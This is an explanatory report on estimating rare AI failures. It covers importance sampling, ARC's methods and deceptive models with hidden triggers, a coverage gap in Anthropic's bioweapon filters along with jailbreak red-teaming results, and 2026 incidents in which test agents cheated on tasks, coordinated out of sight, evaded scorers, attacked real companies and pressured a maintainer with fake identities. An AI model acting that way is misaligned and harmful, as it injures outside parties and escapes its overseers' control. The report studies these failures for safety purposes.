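Importance sampling makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request, and has an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies often. The analyst samples k replies from the unsafe version and grades each one. Every harmful reply gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model, p, divided by its probability under the unsafe version, q. Harmless replies count as zero. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by k:

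estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ p(reply)/q(reply), summed over the harmful replies

In an invented example, the original model has two possible harmful replies, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. The analyst draws ten replies from the unsafe version.

| Reply | Probability, original model | Probability, unsafe version | Weight | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 | 3 |
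| Harmful reply B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Any harmless reply | 0.9999 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 5 |

The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by ten gives 0.0001, the correct answer. Ten replies from the original model would have a 99.9% chance of containing nothing harmful.

The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the unsafe version rarely produces a failure that makes up much of the true rate. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful reply three times in 10,000, while the unsafe version gives it once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then four in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of missing the third reply, which makes the estimate about a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single draw with a weight of 30 raises the estimate to about 75 times the true rate. An analyst who sees only the low estimate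 cannot tell from it that a failure was missed.

### ARC's experiment on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling against an alternative that doesn't require finding a failure. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words. A "failure" occurred when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

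Because the models were small, Wu and Hilton could run each on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and count how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate those probabilities with about 65,000 runs of the model, so few that most of the tokens would not appear even once in ordinary sampling.

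Researchers have tried two forms of importance sampling. The independent-token method adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The random-walk method changes one token at a time but scores the whole input, so it can find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the 512 activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits them into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. Combining each input's first part with every input's remainder turns 65,000 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

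Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, and each does so once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,000 inputs, each unusual value appears six or seven times, but the two almost never occur together. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, and about 43 of them contain both unusual values, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. This works only if the two parts vary independently.

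A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates were typically off, converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
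| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, though even the best method was typically off by a factor of four to six. Its accuracy also varied a lot with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, the random-walk method was off by a factor of about 3 on one kind and 11 on another. Giving quadratic logit decomposition many more samples improved its accuracy only up to a point, because the two parts of the decomposition were not independent.

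These figures make all the methods look better than they would be in practice. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which would have received an infinite penalty under the paper's main score. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer estimating an unknown probability wouldn't have.

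Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They found that importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to estimate too high. They also added their own method, which approaches the failure in stages. If a tenth of the sets of activations that reach each stage pass it, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

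When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it for that reason, though it would produce more false alarms.

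ARC also persists with activation extrapolation because it could help developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, even where nobody can find an input that causes one. With importance sampling, such training amounts to adversarial training, since it means finding bad inputs and training on them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hashes as random immediately gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

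### Rare replies to a single request

Wu and Hilton varied the input and had the model always choose its top-ranked token. In normal use, the choice of token is partly random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that randomness leads to a harmful reply to a fixed request. The researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, none with a jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Another model graded the replies.

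| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks its top token | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful replies to more.

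Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of the models for importance sampling, to avoid sampling 10,000 replies every time. They found a direction associated with refusing by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then partly removed that direction as the model wrote its reply. Removing more of it produced more harmful replies, but also replies the original model would hardly ever write, which made the estimates less stable. They therefore blended in the original model's token probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination.

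The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 replies. The method also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and the advantage was greatest when these faults were rare.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples will contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful replies from the comparison, so they couldn't test the method on the cases where a developer would need it most.

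Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Small changes in wording shifted the estimates by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was just under one in a million, but rose to 19% for one rewording. An accurate estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

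Angell and colleagues dealt with this by combining their estimates with extreme value theory. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups, and the result doesn't show that the method can predict the worst case among new questions.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

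Pernice and Aranguri also start from an unsafe version of the model, but they use a series of blends between it and the original. At each token, both models produce a score for every possible next token, and a blend takes a weighted average of the two sets of scores:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × unsafe score

The blend is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count. Once the compliance rate is below about 50%, they find that its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They extend that line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if a blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, the estimate for the original model would be one in 10,000.

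They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. For ground truth, they sampled 100,000 replies to each request. They then took the requests that the model never complied with in 100 replies and tried to predict which would get at least one compliant reply in 100,000. Their method sorted these requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies.

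The figure of 30 measures how well the method sorts requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are. If every estimate were ten times too high, the sorting would be just as good. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the unsafe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to make their estimates more stable. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

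### Inputs, graders and events nobody has seen

These probabilities all depend on the inputs the analyst chooses. Wu and Hilton's strings of independent random tokens look nothing like real conversations, and Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of requests. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) defined an explicit distribution of prompts, using a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. They then estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers by approaching these failures in stages, which took as few as 200 queries.

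Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. Angell and colleagues needed access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. But the probabilities changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary. They describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, and the figures don't measure how often users would encounter the problem.

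A deceptive model makes the choice of inputs harder still. It might behave well until it receives a particular signal, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might solve one day. If the testers can't generate that signal, even a perfect estimate of the failure probability on their own inputs would miss the danger.

The grader also has to recognise the failure. ARC suggests using a weaker but trusted model as the grader and giving it extra time, experiments and the chance to question the stronger model. It doesn't need to catch every catastrophe, since even a small chance of detection would give a deceptive model a higher estimated risk than a harmless one. But if the stronger model can find a catastrophic action that the grader has no chance of recognising, the estimated risk could be zero for a very dangerous model. False alarms can also hide the difference between the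 deceptive and harmless models if they are more common than the deceptive model's mistakes.

Nobody can check estimates of the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request harmfully. Seeing this happen once would take about 200 billion replies on average. Support for the estimate therefore depends on the method's accuracy at much higher probabilities, and any error in the argument for it matters a great deal. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the unsafe version missed a kind of harmful reply whose true probability is one in a million, that possibility alone adds one in a billion to the risk, which is 200 times the estimate.

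### Estimating from a network's structure

ARC has since turned to estimates that start from a network's weights and involve no random sampling of its behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10^-18. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while waiting to see all three together would take about a billion billion.

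The reduction in sampling depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If one internal feature triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Engineers face the same danger from common-cause failures.

ARC knows that its early methods made this kind of mistake. They modelled a network one layer at a time and did not account for how earlier layers had produced their results. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the second computes it again and checks whether the two match. The answers always match, but a method that treats them as two independent coin flips estimates only a 50% chance that they will.

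ARC now works from a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the network itself, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The estimation method must not assume that the network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones, since a deceptive model would exploit that assumption. ARC expects such methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to explain.

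The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The method uses the weights to calculate how averages, correlations and more complex statistics change from layer to layer. In a test on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, where sampling does worse than guessing zero. It still beat sampling and the other methods tested for probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

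Training breaks the approximation behind these results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. In a trained network, some of the more complex departures can become much more important. ARC hopes to identify these by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months mainly on advancing it.

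In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC has spent very little time on realistic input distributions, has no complete account of how to find structure in a trained network and use it in an estimate, and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The researcher thinks good examples in simple models would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

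## Anthropic's bioweapon filters and the eleven months in which some chats went unfiltered

Testing can't show that a model will never help someone build a weapon, so developers also put safeguards around the model. If one safeguard misses a dangerous request, another may catch it. This redundancy is central to robustness engineering, the practice of designing systems that stay safe when some parts fail. Anthropic uses several filters to guard against biological misuse of its models, but for eleven months a single setting switched them off for about 50,000 people.

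### What redundancy is worth

Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same request 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or once in a million. But suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single fault disables all three. The probability that a dangerous request gets through is then

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000

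The shared fault makes the system about 1,000 times more likely to fail than you would expect from multiplying the safeguards' individual failure probabilities. Adding a fourth safeguard hardly helps if the same fault would disable it too.

Nuclear engineers have allowed for this in their calculations since the 1970s. In the simplest approach, the beta-factor method, they assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all similar components at once, such as a flood, a design error or a maintenance mistake. A common starting value for this fraction, called beta, is 10%. If each safeguard fails one time in 100, a beta of 10% means that all of them fail together one time in 1,000, the same figure as in the example. Adding more identical safeguards can't bring the calculated risk below that figure. Engineers can justify a lower beta by using different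 designs, keeping the equipment in separate places or having different crews maintain it.

Nuclear engineers can estimate beta from decades of equipment failure records from many plants. AI developers have no such records, and many copies of one model can share the same weakness.

### How the filters work

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, AI systems trained to sort text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues (2025) described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed, and used it to generate many artificial examples. They trained one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's replies. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

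The 2025 filters blocked 0.38% of exchanges in real traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built a cheaper replacement at Anthropic, with filters that check each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it, while the model is still writing.

The new system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the model has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens so that a whole conversation isn't flagged because of one odd word. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second stage, which combines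 a probe with a separate classifier and is the only stage that can block a reply.

Unlike the three safeguards in the example, two stages in a row don't back each other up, because a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, together they miss about 2%. The arrangement saves money, and it reduces false alarms because both stages must flag a harmless exchange before the system blocks it. To limit the misses, Cunningham and colleagues made the first stage of an earlier two-stage version very sensitive, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second.

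The redundancy is in the second stage, where the probe uses the model's internal numbers and the other classifier uses the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two detect partly different signs of harm. But a gap in the written rules would carry over to every filter trained on them.

### How Anthropic measured their reliability

To measure how well the filters resist attack, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the replies against a checklist for each question. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist items as a reply from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a "high-risk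 vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries submitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate filters for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| One filter that judges the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 1 in 113,000 |
| Two stages, without probes | 5 | 569,000 | 1 in 114,000 |

These counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, with roughly a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. The time needed to find an attack also points to an improvement. The four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only such attack on the whole-exchange filter took 100 hours.

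Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, with probes, produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, and this version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of all the systems tested.

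Cunningham and colleagues also ran the final version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Since almost all users are harmless, this is close to the false-alarm rate. The red-team results can't be converted into a miss rate, because they measure how many successful strategies people found per query, and those people learned from each attempt. Once someone has a working strategy, others can reuse it.

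In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks. An attacker stuck on one step may need only one answer. Thezvi also notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, seemed much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

### The filters on current models

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in 2026. The company had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so at launch a filter blocked almost all biology questions. A less capable model, Opus 5, answers the blocked questions instead. The filter deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as a safety margin.

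At launch, Fable 5's filters had a wide enough margin to block many harmless questions. In a small outside test by seconds0, they blocked 43 of 60 ordinary exam questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, including all 15 on high-school biology. They blocked none of the 60 questions in other subjects, and an earlier Claude model answered all 120.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Switches can fall because a filter recognizes harmless questions more accurately or because it is more lenient. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags harmful content and research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept Fable 5's biological safeguards,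 according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). An Anthropic support page (2026) lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates that month but gives no figure.

### The contractor chats

Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their replies to help improve them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

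The traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious exchanges. This was a common-cause failure, because one wrong setting disabled both the safeguard and the means of noticing that it was off. Another barrier was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic left to outside vendors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even a would-be attacker with basic technical skills, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models for weaknesses.

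The gap closed in April 2026. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, reports how Anthropic discovered the gap. That month, an outside tip alerted the company to a separate flaw that had let a few contractors obtain an access key. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview model without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off that access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

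To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors assigned to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the contractors, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations covered knowledge that could be used for good or bad purposes.

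The review is good evidence that misuse wasn't widespread, but weaker evidence that there was none. It depends on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations. The sample of assigned attacks was also small, even though a malicious contractor could have hidden most easily among them. By the rule of three, if 30 transcripts contain nothing concerning, up to about 10% of the group could still be concerning, which would be more than 30 of the 378.

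Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that useful help with a biological weapon takes repeated conversations over weeks. Thezvi agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but thinks a single conversation could still matter a great deal if it removes the one obstacle holding an attacker back. Reading the transcripts can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how weapons projects fail.

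### Why tests of the filter missed the gap

When Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026, the gap had been open for eight months. Their measurements could all be correct, because they tested what the filters do with the exchanges that reach them. If c is the share of harmful requests that pass through the filter and m is the filter's miss rate, the share that gets through overall is

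(1 − c) + c × m

If a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, and 2% of harmful requests take a route without a filter, about 3% get through. Making the filter ten times better would only lower that to about 2.1%, and more red-teaming of the filter would never reveal the requests that bypass it. Attackers who learned of the unfiltered route would also move to it, increasing the share of harmful requests that go unfiltered.

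If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would also see a good chance that their chats had never passed through them, with no jailbreak involved. Thezvi criticizes the mistake itself less than how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. ai.rud.is also considers the gap serious, even though the review found no clear misuse, because the same fault stopped both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

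Anthropic wrote that the gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web. Its February 2026 risk report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, and it changed that rating to low. Anthropic hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in the February report. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the February rating was the risk if the report's argument was sound, but the argument relied on the false assumption that the filters covered everyone whose chats needed filtering.

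A nuclear engineer would have included an allowance for such a fault before anyone found one. Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how large that allowance should be. The filters did not cover at least one large group of users for about 11 of the 14 months between May 2025 and mid-July 2026, when the August report's coverage ends. One case can't supply a reliable beta, and this figure isn't the share of all traffic affected, but an allowance of zero is hard to defend.

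Engineers also test safety equipment from end to end by triggering the sensor and checking that the valve closes. An AI developer could set its filter to block a harmless test message, then send that message through every route to the model and check that it gets blocked. It could also watch for suspiciously few flags. If contractors' chats had set off the January filters as often as ordinary traffic did, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags. A count of zero would have stood out, as long as the counter didn't depend on the same setting as the filter.

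Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Despite the criticisms, Thezvi is grateful for the disclosure and for now accepts a low rating for biological risk. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns a different repeated error, in which training accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. It argues that reliable processes will matter more as developers hand work to AI systems and fewer people check each step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in some of the environments used to test its models, where the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

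## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems during tests

The gap in Anthropic's filters gave people access to a model without its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a different kind of failure, in which AI agents attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These incidents are some of the first real data on how often advanced models take dangerous actions, but the failure rate calculated from them depends heavily on what one counts.

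### What happened

On 8 July, OpenAI started a set of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and while looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The figures are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

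OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

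Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used one security firm's leaked credentials to get into the firm's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end a task it could no longer complete, but the command to stop didn't work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

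AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. In late July, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

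### Which failure rate?

Anthropic's first search found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access:

3 / 141,006 ≈ 2 in 100,000

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan found the same three incidents, the fourth one and nothing else as severe:

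4 / 481,000,000 ≈ 8 in a billion

The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, even though it includes one more incident. The wider scan included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents. Most of these transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and an automatic filter passed only 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. A model without internet access can't attack a real company, so adding millions of such transcripts lowers the rate but provides almost no evidence about what the model would do if it had access.

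The table counts runs rather than incidents. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The last row uses a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Reference class | Runs with unauthorised attacks or other unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Anthropic's wide scan | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
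| Anthropic's tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All of AISI's runs in this exercise | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

None of these figures is the failure rate of Claude or of AI agents in general. The first row is the share of Anthropic's recorded activity that contained an attack. It could help Anthropic predict next year's number of incidents if its mix of models and tasks stays the same. The second row would be useful to someone planning similar tests on similar networks. The last row is relevant to someone deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a hard hacking task, an open connection and no filters, but it is of little use for predicting what happens when an office worker asks a model to edit a spreadsheet.

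The rates differ so much because each is the product of two probabilities:

incident rate = P(the agent has an opportunity) × P(it attacks, given the opportunity)

Suppose that only 60 of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a task the agent couldn't solve. With six attacks, the models would then have attacked in 10% of the runs where they had the opportunity. Anthropic can make these opportunities rarer by fixing its network. How often a model attacks when it has the opportunity depends on the model, and that rate matters more as people give agents real access to more systems.

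The counts are also too small to support precise rates. If incidents were independent, three of them would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs. Some incidents may also be missing, since the first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, where the fourth incident was later found. The wide scan found all four known incidents, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan, and a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. AISI has also been searching its own past tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that around 40,000 transcripts had been scanned so far.

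### Why 700 agents are not 700 independent failures

If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had an independent 1% chance of joining the attack on Hugging Face, about 12 would have joined. The chance of 700 or more joining would be less than one in 10^1,000.

OpenAI launched far more than 1,200 agents, which makes 700 attackers less surprising by itself. If 50,000 agents each had an independent 1.4% chance of attacking someone, you would expect 700 attackers, but they would have chosen different targets at different times. The actual attackers had all used the message board, and they attacked one company over about two days.

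A shared cause of attacks can raise expected harm even when the average number of attackers stays the same. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 1% chance of attacking, the average is 12 attackers, and the number will almost always be between 2 and 22. If a shared cause instead makes 700 of them attack one time in 58, and none attack otherwise, the average is still about 12. But if harm grows with the square of the number of attackers, because a large group can do things that single agents can't, the expected harm is about 54 times higher in the second case. On the OpenAI message board, Wijk and colleagues found that agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

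Correlation also reduces what a developer can learn from a large test. Statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent trials that a group of n correlated ones is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two trials, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. Running 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.1 gives about as much information as running ten independent ones. A developer that ran 1,200 such agents and saw no attacks could not apply the rule of three as if the trials were independent.

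One reason for the correlation is that copies of a model share the same weaknesses. AISI's test separates the effect of shared weaknesses fairly well from the effect of the setting, because seven models attempted the same kind of challenge. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other six models did so in 1 of their 79 runs.

The agents also shared a setting. One outside company built all the exercises in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, and the four attacks by Opus 4.7 followed from one unlucky choice of name for a fictional company. At OpenAI, many agents made the same mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got the answers. Their efforts to get around this check led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues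 know, OpenAI had not set up the check, and the answers would have passed.

Communication between agents strengthened these effects. One OpenAI agent took charge of several projects and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. On a smaller scale, one agent at AISI left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used, so AISI's nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent evidence either.

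### Did the models believe the targets were simulated?

Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

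Most of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, change some of the information it is given, and count how often it continues the attack. The tools are simulated, so the replays harm no one.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence following only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without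 those signs.

An unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the model from using the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action because it is already following it.

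The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 usually answered that its target was a real company, but also said it had permission to attack. Stronger evidence that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

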